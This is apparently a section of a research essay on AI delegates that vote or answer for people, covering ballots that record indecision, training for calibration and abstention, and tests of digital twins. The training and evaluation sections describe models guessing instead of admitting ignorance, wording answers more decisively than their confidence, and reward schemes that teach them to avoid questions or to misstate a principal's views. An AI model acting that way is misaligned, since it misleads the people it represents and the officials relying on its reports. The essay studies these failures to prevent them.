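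A more serious problem for the claim about representation is that none of the 252 people had abstained. All of them had chosen at least three projects, so the AI had real choices to approximate for each missing ballot. Real abstainers may have made no such choices. If Joan stays at home because she would be happy with any of the projects, her absence expresses her view accurately, and there is no missing representation to restore. Under equal shares, an AI ballot in her name would also direct part of the budget. With 126 human ballots and 94 artificial ones, the AI would direct about 43% of it.

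Majumdar and colleagues accept part of this. They say their proposal is for people who want to take part but face barriers, and that representing people who abstain deliberately would be irrelevant or even unwelcome. But if a survey shows that Joan has little interest in politics, we still can't tell whether she abstained because the website put her off or because she didn't mind who won. A paper ballot would help her in the first case, but she needs nothing in the second.

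The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that artificial delegates produce results in line with full turnout, but full turnout is the right benchmark only if non-voters have views that their votes would express. It is also unclear how many non-voters would want a delegate. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) notes that about one in ten Dutch voters uses a proxy in national elections, but that no study has shown that offering delegation leads would-be abstainers to delegate in a real election.

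### How an experiment in Brazil lost its ties

An experiment with Brazilian policy proposals collected data on indifference, but the researchers removed it before they tested any AI. *Understanding Political Divisiveness using Online Participation data* (Navarrete, Macedo and colleagues, 2022) describes a website the researchers ran during the 2022 presidential election, where people compared proposals from the candidates' programmes. Participants could pick one of two proposals or answer "Equal", and the researchers excluded the "Equal" answers from their analysis. On another screen, participants could approve of proposals, disapprove of them or record no preference. The researchers left out the no-preference responses when they converted the approvals into comparisons.

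Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, then used these data, 8,719 choices by 267 people among 67 proposals, to train digital twins. After training on half of the participants, the models predicted the choices of the other half from facts such as age, education and political leaning. In the latest account, Gudiño-Rosero's thesis, the best of six models was right 76.7% of the time and three others 69–70%. The prompt told the models to name only option A or B. These figures therefore apply to pairs where the person had made a choice, and don't show how a twin would treat a pair the person considered equal.

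The models in the experiment also shared a default. Before training, with the randomness setting at zero, they always chose whichever proposal came first. If delegates like these voted for 45 undecided people, whoever ordered the proposals on the ballot would decide the result.

Training reduced this problem but didn't remove it. Gudiño and colleagues asked each question twice, swapping the order of the proposals. Two of the models gave the same answer both times in more than 70% of cases, and the others were less consistent, despite similar accuracy. For comparison, Navarrete and colleagues found that people who saw the same pair again ranked it the same way 89% of the time, excluding ties. A delegate could run this check on itself and abstain when swapping the options changes its answer. This would reveal the delegate's uncertainty about Joan, but not whether Joan herself was undecided.

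The twins were more useful for estimating what the whole group thought. A random 5% of participants, or about 13 people, reproduced roughly 30% of the variation in the proposals' popularity. Adding predictions for another fifth of the group raised this to about 75%. A town could use such an estimate to decide which proposals to discuss, without casting a vote in anyone's name.

Gudiño-Rosero also warns of "political deskilling", in which people who trust their twins stop trying to understand what they are voting on. If that happens, delegation will leave more principals undecided, and the delegates will have less information about their principals' views.

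### Ballots that leave room for doubt

Whether a delegate can report doubt in a vote depends on the ballot, and whether the doubt affects the result depends on the counting rule. In the opening example, the same 100 people get very different results:

| Rule | What happens to the 45 undecided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "no" only, with the shared default | 36 become "no" and 9 become "yes" | Fails, 39 to 61 |
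| Abstention allowed, majority of votes cast | They don't count | Passes, 30 to 25 |
| Half a vote to each side | Each side gains 22.5 | Passes, 52.5 to 47.5 |
| Abstention allowed, majority of all 100 needed | They have the effect of a "no" | Fails, with 30 of the 51 votes needed |
| Abstention allowed, at least 60 votes needed | They don't count | No valid result, with 55 votes |

Abstentions and half votes both keep the lead of five. The last two rules let abstentions block the plan, which may be reasonable if the group wants broad support before it changes anything. In both cases the organisers can at least see that 45 people were undecided, whereas with the forced vote they see 61 opponents.

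Ballots with more than two options can fail to record doubt in other ways. When Majumdar and colleagues derived approval ballots from Aarau's points, they counted any project with no points as disapproved, so a project Joan had never read about looked the same as one she hated. Navarrete and colleagues' websites handled this better by letting people approve, disapprove or abstain on each proposal, and then rank only the ones they had approved. Joan could abstain on a proposal she didn't know about without being counted as disapproving of it.

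A ranked ballot that allows ties can record indifference but not indecision. Suppose an undecided Joan prefers plan A+ to plan A but, as in the small-improvement test, can't rank either one against plan B. She can't express this with ties, because if A ties with B and B ties with A+, then A ties with A+. She needs a ballot that lets her rank A+ above A without ranking B against either. A method that compares options in pairs, such as Schulze's, can handle that ballot.

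Even when voters can record doubt, the published result may not show it. The Brazilian studies scored each proposal by the share of its comparisons that it won, ignoring ties. Suppose 100 people compare two proposals, and 12 prefer the first, 8 prefer the second and 80 consider them equal. The first proposal scores 60%, the same as if 60 people had preferred it and 40 the other. Publishing the number of ties beside the score would solve this.

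A ballot for delegates could also have separate boxes for "my principal is undecided" and "I don't know my principal's view". If 15 of the 45 abstentions in the opening example came from delegates that didn't know, the organisers could ask those 15 principals directly. The plan leads by only five votes, so their answers could change the result.

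## Training experiments: calibration, abstention and the faithful expression of doubt

Separate boxes for "my principal is undecided" and "I don't know my principal's view" are useful only if the delegate ticks the right one. Whether it does depends largely on its training, in which developers score a model's answers and adjust the model to give more answers that score well. If they score only for accuracy, the model learns to tick neither box and guess a definite view instead.

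### Why scoring by accuracy removes doubt

Suppose a person with Joan's record would say "support" 40% of the time, "oppose" 35% and "don't know" 25%. A delegate that always answers "support" is right 40% of the time. One that gives the three answers in those proportions is right only 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 34.5% of the time. Training for accuracy therefore favours the first delegate, which never says "don't know". The same happens whenever "don't know" isn't the most likely answer.

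Developers can avoid this by asking for a probability for every answer and using a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probabilities. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between each stated probability and what happened, counting 1 for the answer the person gave and 0 for the others. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the person's actual answer. Lower is better for both. These are the average scores in the example:

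| Delegate's report (support, oppose, don't know) | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 35%, 25% | 0.655 | 1.08 |
| 50%, 45%, 5% | 0.715 | 1.31 |
| 53%, 47%, 0% | 0.749 | infinite |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.200 | infinite |

A delegate scores best under both rules by reporting the true proportions. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is especially heavy for a delegate that assigns zero probability to "don't know", because it becomes infinite if even one person gives that answer.

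A proper scoring rule rewards the right probability whether the 25% reflects Joan's own wavering or the delegate's ignorance. But it includes "don't know" among Joan's possible answers, and a delegate that learns to predict that answer scores better.

### Paying a model to hold back

Most tests of language models give them no reason to admit ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare the models to students taking an exam in which a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank. Guessing can only raise the score, so the best strategy is to answer every question. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

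They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is above t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1, 75% means 3 and 90% means 9. (The paper gives 2 for the middle case, but that is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds.) Because the instructions state the threshold, the same model can be bold in one task and cautious in another. Joan could set 50% for sweaters and 90% for anything her delegate tells the city.

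In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the same rule with t at 50%. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. If the reward separates only right from wrong, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, so the model has no reason to prefer it. With the three-level reward, "I don't know" scores higher than a wrong answer but lower than a right one.

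They compared this with R-Tuning, an older method that trains a model to imitate examples of "I don't know". In their version, they asked the model each question 256 times and, if it never answered correctly, replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on factual questions with relevant documents supplied.

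| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Imitating correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Reward for right or wrong only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL, "I don't know" earns −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| TruthRL, "I don't know" earns 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| TruthRL, "I don't know" earns 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

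Both methods that ignored abstention almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, as expected from the scoring example. The three-level reward cut wrong answers by more than half, and the model also got more questions right than before training.

The last three rows correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. Raising the reward for "I don't know" from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by 3.6 points, but it also reduced right answers by 6.1 points. That may be acceptable when Joan's name is going on a public record but not when she wants dinner. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the size of this reward controls the trade-off, and that moderate rewards reduce accuracy only slightly, particularly in larger models.

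Training can also make a model abstain too often. Wei and colleagues tested their models on school mathematics, which the training had not covered. The original model solved 83.0% of the problems. After R-Tuning it answered "I don't know" to 91.3% and solved 2.4%, while the TruthRL model solved 84.6%. A delegate that abstained as often as the R-Tuning model would send nearly everything back to Joan, including questions she had already answered.

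### An answer that looks like an abstention

In all these experiments, "I don't know" is an abstention, because each question has an answer that the model doesn't know. For a delegate, "she is undecided" can be the right answer, so a grader that treats it the same as "I cannot tell" trains the delegate not to distinguish its principal's indecision from its own ignorance.

Consider a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and three ways to grade doubt. The first grader gives 0 for any expression of doubt. The second gives any expression of doubt 1 point if Joan is undecided and 0 otherwise. The third treats "she is undecided" like any other answer and gives 0 only for "I cannot tell". Suppose that in one case the delegate is 80% sure Joan is undecided, with a 15% chance that she supports the rule. In another, it is 60% sure that she supports the rule, with a 25% chance that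 she is undecided. Its expected scores are:

| Case | Grader | "She supports it" | "She is undecided" | "I cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably undecided | First | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| | Second | −0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| | Third | −0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Probably in favour | First | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| | Second | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| | Third | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0 |

Under the first grader, a delegate gains nothing by finding out that Joan is undecided, because it gets the same score for having no idea what she thinks. The second rewards it for abstaining even when it has a fairly good idea that she is in favour. Only the third gives it a reason to distinguish Joan's indecision from its own ignorance of her view.

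R-Tuning would cause a further problem for delegates that speak in the principal's voice, as Habermolt's agents do. The training data would contain "I don't know" wherever the model had failed to guess a person's view. Many of those people would have firm opinions, so the delegate would learn to present people as undecided when it didn't know their views.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a study of training methods, does make a similar distinction. It uses an AI judge to sort responses into "answer", "abstain" and "unanswerable". In an "unanswerable" response, the model claims that the question can't be answered for lack of information, whereas abstaining is a choice by the model. The parallel with Joan is imperfect, since a delegate can have all the information there is about her and find that she is torn.

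### Training a model to say how sure it is

Abstention is all or nothing, so a delegate will often do better to answer and state its confidence. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) used an early method of estimating that confidence. As *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) describes it, the researchers asked a model whether an answer was true or false and took the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence.

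Damani and colleagues' own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), trains the model to state a confidence q alongside its answer. The reward is

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the best q is p itself, and the average reward is then p². An answer that is 60% likely to be right earns 0.36 with an honest "60%" but only 0.20 with a claim of certainty. Since p² rises with p, the model also has a reason to choose its most likely answer.

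This works with the Brier score but fails with the logarithmic one, because the logarithmic penalty has no limit. Suppose the model's best answer is 40% likely to be right. With an honest confidence, it would earn 0.40 − 0.67 = −0.27 on average. But if it gave an absurd answer and put its confidence at 0%, it would earn 0, so training would reward deliberate mistakes. (The problem doesn't arise when the model gives a probability for every answer, because it then has no answer to choose.)

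The method's main weakness for a delegate is that it gives a probability for only one answer. In the opening example, the delegate would say "support, 40% sure", which is honest but doesn't tell the city whether the remaining 60% is opposition or doubt. Damani and colleagues accept that a full set of probabilities is sometimes more useful. They limit themselves to one answer because most of their questions have too many possible answers to list, whereas the zoning question has three.

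They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download, on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from two paragraphs. In a third of the cases they removed one of those paragraphs, and in another third they removed both. They then sorted the answers by stated confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

| | Accuracy | Gap on the trained task | Gap on six other tests |
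|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Training made calibration almost perfect on the trained task and lowered accuracy by about one point, but calibration was much worse on unfamiliar questions. Telling the accuracy-trained model to think about its uncertainty reduced its calibration gap only from 0.37 to 0.34, so a line in a delegate's instructions is a poor substitute for training.

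A model with a small gap can still be poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The RLCR model gave a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. Overall, a delegate like that would be right about as often as it claimed, but its confidence would be only a rough guide to which of its statements about Joan to trust. On unfamiliar tests, the model's confidence in rival answers also tended to add up to more than 100%, as if it were 70% sure that Joan supported the rule and 60% sure that she opposed it.

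Damani and colleagues note that their method doesn't separate uncertainty due to missing information from uncertainty in the outcome itself. This distinction is close to the one between a delegate's uncertainty and its principal's. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence a model states while still reasoning, but its reward has the same form.

### How often current models guess

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including some with unknown answers, false premises or too little detail, and some that were a matter of opinion. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason at length before answering made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science, which this training covered.

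Those models are now more than a year old, and the leading ones in autumn 2026 differ widely. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, on the questions it fails to answer correctly. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. The company put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% in late October.

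Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. The rate for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was 59% (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The increase doesn't necessarily mean the newer model guesses more, because Artificial Analysis had changed some of the questions in October.

A model that guesses a lot may still answer more questions correctly. The company also publishes a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 to Claude Opus 5.5's 48. These scores and the guessing rates imply that Claude answered about 65% of all questions correctly and 17% wrongly, against 59% and 5% for Gemini. The share of wrong answers may matter more for a delegate, because Joan can supply a missing answer but may never find out about a wrong one.

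Kalai and colleagues argued that guessing would persist until the main rankings stopped rewarding it. The overall index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October gives 5% of its weight to not guessing and 10% to factual accuracy. This modest change gives developers some reason to reduce guessing.

### Matching words to confidence

Delegates mostly express confidence in words, such as "she'd probably support it". Calibration is how well the stated confidence matches the facts, while faithful expression is how well the wording matches the model's own confidence. A delegate that is 60% sure but says "Joan definitely supports the rule" has expressed its confidence unfaithfully, even if Joan does support the rule.

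In 2024, Yona and colleagues proposed measuring this by comparing how decisively a model worded an answer with how consistently it gave the same answer when asked again. They found that models tended to sound decisive even when their answers varied. *MetaFaith* (2025) tried to improve the match with prompts modelled on the way people reflect on their own thinking. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found a related mismatch in models that reason at length, which often failed to state that a problem had no solution even when their internal workings indicated it.

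A delegate's wording has to convey both its principal's attitude and its own confidence about that attitude. Suppose someone asks Joan's delegate ten times where she stands on a proposal. If it answers "she supports it" six times and "she opposes it" four times, a faithful summary is "I think she supports it, but I'm not sure". "Joan isn't sure" would wrongly attribute the delegate's doubt to her. If it answers "she is torn" all ten times, it should say so without hedging.

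A test that only looked for hesitant language would get the second case wrong. It would count "torn" as a hedge and mark the delegate down for sounding less certain than it was. The test would have to score words about the delegate's knowledge, such as "I think", separately from words that describe Joan, such as "torn".

Giving a reason also makes it clear whose doubt it is. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions from more than 4,000 World Bank reports. When the reports don't support an answer, it says "I don't know", briefly explains why and suggests how to rephrase the question. More than 2,200 people used it over five months, and in interviews users said they treated these refusals as a guide to what the reports covered. Joan's delegate could likewise say "She has never discussed zoning with me, so you would have to ask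 her", which would be hard to mistake for saying that she has no opinion.

### Training agents to ask

A model can also learn when to refer a question back to its user. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite precise software and research requests vaguely, then trained an agent to complete the tasks with help from a simulated user who could see the original request. On top of the task reward, the agent received 0.05 if all its questions were easy for the user to answer from that request. It lost 0.1 for each question that the user considered and then answered with "I don't know", and 0.5 for each one that would have required the user to do research.

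In the software task, the agent had to find the parts of a program that needed changing. After training, it asked questions about 100% of vague requests, up from 50%, and still seldom asked about precise ones. Its score for finding the right parts rose from 38.6 to 56.3. An agent trained without the reward for good questions asked more and more questions that were hard or impossible to answer.

Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience work with the agent on real software problems. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, while the comparison models did so in 35%, and people rated the number of questions "about right" in 79% of cases. Their overall score for the agent was 3.75, against 3.45 for the untrained version and 3.79 for OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5. Some complained that it asked generic questions or repeated itself when they couldn't supply a detail.

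The penalty for "I don't know" makes sense for these users, because each has a complete request in mind and a question outside it wastes her time. With Joan, "I don't know" may be what the delegate needs to learn. Leaving aside any benefit to the task, an agent under this reward gains from a single easy question only if the chance of an "I don't know" is below one in three. At one in three, the expected reward (0.05 × 2/3) equals the expected penalty (0.1 × 1/3). The agent would learn to avoid the subjects its principal is most likely to be undecided about. A better reward would count a first "I don't know" as useful information and penalise the agent only for needlessly asking again.

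### What carries over from facts to people

A proper scoring rule works just as well for Joan's answers as for historical dates, provided that "don't know" is one of the possible outcomes. The same thresholds apply, with "she is undecided" counted as an answer.

The method of removing paragraphs is especially promising. Developers could give a delegate Joan's interview with the passages about housing cut out, then score its probabilities against what she really said. A delegate that called her undecided whenever it found a gap would score badly, because hiding her opinion doesn't change it. It would learn to lower its confidence instead. Wei and colleagues gave their models documents that played much the same role as an interview would, and the models kept most of their improvement on question sets they hadn't been trained on.

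A model that has learned to admit ignorance of facts may not admit ignorance about people. Kalai and colleagues show why models invent facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Joan's opinions do follow patterns, since her age and party help predict them. A model can therefore guess them more accurately than birthdays, but it is also harder for the model to detect that its guess is based on people like Joan rather than on Joan herself.

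Joan's answers, unlike the date of a battle, may also change from one month to the next. If people with her record repeat their answers only 80% of the time, a delegate that claims to be 95% sure what she will say next time is overconfident, however good its information. Some errors will be beyond the delegate's control. The right answer to nearly every question it faces depends on context outside the question. Kalai and colleagues leave such cases out but suggest extending their theory to cover them.

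### Survey answers as training data

Researchers have trained models on people's survey answers, though not with doubt in mind. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) used 3,362 questions to train models to predict the full spread of answers within a group, such as people of one age or party. The predictions were up to 46% closer to the real answers than those of other methods. This training suits the scoring rules described above, but it would teach a delegate how people in Joan's groups answer rather than how Joan does.

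Other studies train models on individual people's responses. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) reduced every answer to one of two categories, which left no way to record doubt, and its predictions were less accurate on questions that more people had left unanswered. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) trained a model on individual respondents' answers to two American surveys. Where it gave a model worked examples instead of training, the examples came only from people with a recorded answer to the question. Jarrett and colleagues' fine-tuned representatives could have learned to express doubt from what people wrote, but nobody measured whether they did.

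No published study seems to have trained a model on individual people's "don't know" answers to predict when a particular person will be undecided. Some survey data used for training may contain such answers without anyone having pointed this out.

A suitable dataset would need to record more than an ordinary survey does. Researchers could collect it in four steps:

1. Interview each person at length about her life and views, and keep the transcript.
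2. Put a set of policy questions to her. A random half of the people get a "no opinion" option and the rest don't.
3. Ask everyone how strong the case is on each side, and ask those who are unsure why. The reasons on offer should include missing facts, never having thought about it, not minding, being torn and being unable to rank the options.
4. Repeat the questions a month later. Half of each group gets the same form again, and the other half gets the other form.

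A person who says "support" on one form and "no opinion" on the other may have answered differently because of the form or because she changed her mind in between. Giving some people the same form twice shows how much answers change with time alone.

In training, the delegate would receive the transcript, sometimes with passages removed, and the exact form it has to fill in. It would give probabilities for "supports", "opposes" and each kind of doubt, and a proper scoring rule would grade them. If no answer's probability reached the threshold, the delegate would say "I cannot tell". Nobody has to decide which of Joan's two answers is the real one, because the delegate sees the form and learns how she answers when it lets her avoid taking a side and when it doesn't.

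The choice of questions would largely determine the cost. With 2,000 people and 20 questions, the first round would produce 40,000 answers, half of them on forms with the "no opinion" option. If people chose that option about 3% of the time, the rate at which Europeans left questions unanswered in the European Social Survey, the round would give only about 600 examples of doubt to divide among all the reasons. At 22%, the rate the American experiment found for political labels, it would give about 4,400.

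The data would still lack one kind of doubt, because people who have a view and prefer to hide it are unlikely to tick a box that says so. Researchers could estimate how many there are by comparing answers some people give in private with those others give aloud to an interviewer, but this would not label any individual. A delegate could learn from such data that some of Joan's neighbours are hiding their opinions, but not whether she is.

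## How a delegate's report of doubt can be checked

A developer who has trained a delegate to report doubt can't check its reports about Joan by comparing totals alone. The delegate can say "don't know" as often as Joan does, but on the wrong questions, as happens with simulated publics.

Take 400 questions whose answers the delegate hasn't seen. Joan says "don't know" to 80 of them. Her delegate says so on 20, and is right on 15. Its precision, the share of its "don't know" reports that are right, is 15/20, or 75%. Its recall, the share of Joan's "don't know" answers that it found, is 15/80, or 19%. For the other 65, it gave her an opinion she didn't express. Here is how it compares with two delegates that know nothing about her:

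| Delegate | Says "don't know" | Right | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan's delegate | 20 | 15 | 75% | 19% |
| Picks 80 questions at random | 80 | about 16 | 20% | 20% |
| Always says "don't know" | 400 | 80 | 20% | 100% |

The random delegate matches Joan's total exactly and has slightly better recall than the real delegate. The last row shows why recall is not useful without precision.

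Forcing the totals to match can make individual answers less accurate. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, adjusted twins' answers to a personality questionnaire so that their overall distribution matched people's. After the adjustment, the twins' answers to each question correlated less well with those of the people they copied.

Even 400 questions give only a rough estimate for one person. With 20 "don't know" reports to judge, the margin of error on the 75% precision is about 19 points either way, so a developer would need to pool results from many principals.

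### How often Joan agrees with herself

A recall of 19% is poor, but it should be judged against how consistently Joan repeats her own answers rather than against 100%. Suppose an interviewer asks her the same 400 questions two weeks later, and she repeats only 48 of her 80 "don't know" answers. The human benchmark for recall is then 48/80, or 60%, and her delegate's 19% is about a third of that.

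Joan's own consistency is a fair benchmark only for a delegate that says "don't know" about as often as she does. Suppose she has a 60% chance of saying "don't know" each time she is asked any of 133 questions, and never says it about the rest. She would say it about 80 times in the first interview and repeat about 48 of those answers in the second, as in the example. A delegate that recognised all 133 questions and said "don't know" to every one would have a precision of 60%, which matches Joan's consistency, and a recall of 100%, which exceeds it.

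Two large datasets include such retests. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants then took several surveys, and took them again two weeks later. In the latest version of the study, from November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 used each person's interview and other survey answers to predict their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey. It matched 72.8% of them, while the people themselves gave the same answer again 79.5% of the time. (Three of the researchers later co-founded the digital-twin start-up Simile.)

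The other dataset, Twin-2K-500, is public. In it, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions over three rounds (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025, *Database Report*). A fourth round repeated 88 of them, and each person saw the same version of each experiment as before, so a change in wording can't explain a changed answer. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) puts the accuracy of the original twins at 71.7%, about 87.7% of the human benchmark. This implies that people scored about 82% against their own earlier answers.

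Neither benchmark measures doubt directly. The 88 repeated questions ask for purchases, ratings and estimates, and Park and colleagues' accuracy figure counts all matching answers alike. To learn whether a delegate recognises doubt, a developer would have to calculate precision and recall separately for "don't know" answers.

The time between interviews also matters. Park and colleagues compared their two-week retest with reliability estimates from older surveys that had questioned people two years apart. Those estimates allowed for real changes of mind, but the two-week agreement was still higher on 108 of 131 questions. Park and colleagues suggest that people remembering their earlier answers, or answering online, may have raised it. If Joan repeats "don't know" partly because she remembers saying it, the 60% benchmark is somewhat too demanding for her delegate.

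### What dividing by human consistency hides

Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. For Park and colleagues' best simulation, that gives 72.8/79.5, or 92%. The headline figure in an earlier version of the study was 85%. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* correctly reported that the agents replicated people's answers 85% as accurately as the people did themselves. But Scientific American's *Can a Generative AI Agent Accurately Mimic My Personality?* reported that the two sets of answers were "85 percent identical". If people repeat about 80% of their answers, a ratio of 85% means only about 68% of answers matched. The latest version of the study moves the ratio to the supplement.

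The ratio also makes weak methods look good. Giving everyone the most common answer requires no information about any individual, but it would have matched 59.3% of the survey answers, which becomes 75% when divided by 79.5%.

For a delegate that is supposed to report doubt, a bigger problem is that the ratio doesn't show which answers were wrong. Suppose Joan answers 100 questions twice, repeating 80 answers and changing 20, and two delegates are compared with her first answers. One matches 72 of the 80 repeated answers and none of the 20 she changed. The other matches 56 of the repeated answers and 16 of the changed ones. Both match 72 answers in total and so score 90%, but the first misreported 8 apparently settled views and the second 24. Publishing separate results for repeated and changed answers would show this difference.

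A delegate can even score above 100% by hiding doubt. Suppose Joan answers a long list of questions twice, with an 80% chance of saying "yes" to each question each time. Her two sets of answers will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A delegate that always says "yes" will match her 80% of the time and score 118% (80/68), without revealing that she says "no" one time in five.

### Words, repeated answers and token probabilities

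All of this assumes that the developer knows when the delegate is in doubt. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. The developer could look up the token probability of each answer, ask the delegate the same question many times and count the answers, or ask it to state its probabilities in words. These methods can give very different results.

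*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, October 2026) had three models predict how people in 66 countries and regions had answered the World Values Survey. On 37% of questions, the answer to which a model gave the highest stated percentage differed from the one with the highest token probability. The token probabilities were concentrated on one or two answers, while the stated percentages were more spread out than people's real answers. Average entropy, a measure of spread, was 0.77 for people's answers, 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated percentages and 0.17 to 0.51 for the token probabilities. The stated percentages were closer to the real distributions overall, but the top answers from both were about equally accurate.

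So when asked for percentages, Joan's delegate might put "don't know" at 40%, "support" at 35% and "oppose" at 25%, even though its token probabilities for those answers are 2%, 90% and 8%. If the city asks for a single answer, it will almost certainly get "support".

Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the stated percentages and the token probabilities. With a weight of 20% on the token probabilities, the example becomes 32% "don't know", 46% "support" and 22% "oppose". The average keeps much of the spread of the stated percentages, but its top answer is the one the model would give. Across six models and three sets of survey questions, averaging raised agreement with the model's own top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, and moved the percentages slightly further from people's real answers. Averaging is reasonable if the aim is to describe how a model behaves. But if Joan really doesn't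 know, it replaces a correct report with a wrong one, and the developer should instead change what the delegate tells the city. The study covered only the answers of whole groups.

Park and colleagues ran their simulations of 200 individuals twice. The survey answers were the same both times in 95–96% of cases, although more than a quarter of the answers were wrong. Confidence estimated from how often answers were repeated would therefore have been far too high. The probabilities the model stated were well calibrated, but so were those from a simulation given only demographic facts. The Brier skill score, which measures the improvement over giving everyone the same overall percentages, was 0.28 for simulations given interviews and surveys and 0.03 for those given demographic facts.

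Stated probabilities are therefore a better starting point than repeated answers. But the city sees only the delegate's final words, so a developer also has to check those words against Joan's answers.

### Answering only when confident

In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, Chan, Di and colleagues (2025) tested a twin that used token probabilities to decide when to answer. They recruited 88 paid online survey-takers, who each answered 25 questions about their background and three short surveys on subjects such as immigration, crime and health. OpenAI's GPT-4o then predicted their answers to 43 more questions on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. The twin filled in an answer if its token probability was above 75%, and otherwise returned the question to the person.

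The twin answered 51.1% of the questions, with a mean error of 0.97 points. Its mean error across all 43 questions was 1.22, which implies about 1.48 on those it handed back, so its confidence was some guide to its accuracy. People gave their own answers before they saw the twin's, so the twin's answers could not have influenced theirs.

An error of nearly a point matters a good deal near the middle of the scale, where it can turn a neutral answer into a mild opinion. And the threshold tests only the delegate's uncertainty. A twin that assigns a 95% probability to Joan answering 0 passes the threshold and fills in the right number, but this doesn't show whether it can tell which kind of doubt, if any, lies behind her answer.

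### Sets of possible answers

Instead of answering or staying silent, a delegate can give a set of answers that is likely to include the right one. A method called conformal prediction guarantees how often it will, without assuming that the model's probabilities are accurate. For a 90% guarantee, it works like this:

1. Collect 99 questions that Joan has answered and the delegate hasn't seen.
2. For each one, subtract the probability that the delegate gave to her real answer from 1. A high score means her answer surprised it.
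3. Sort the scores and take the 90th lowest. Say it is 0.8.
4. For a new question, include every answer whose score would be 0.8 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 20%.

Joan's delegate could then turn its probabilities into reports like these:

| Support, oppose, don't know | Set | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 6%, 4% | Support | "She supports it" |
| 6%, 9%, 85% | Don't know | "She doesn't know" |
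| 50%, 12%, 38% | Support, don't know | "She supports it or doesn't know" |
| 35%, 33%, 32% | All three | "I cannot tell" |

If "don't know" is one of the possible answers, the method distinguishes Joan's doubt from her delegate's. The delegate gives a set containing only "don't know" when it predicts that Joan would say she doesn't know, and a set containing every answer when it can't predict what she would say.

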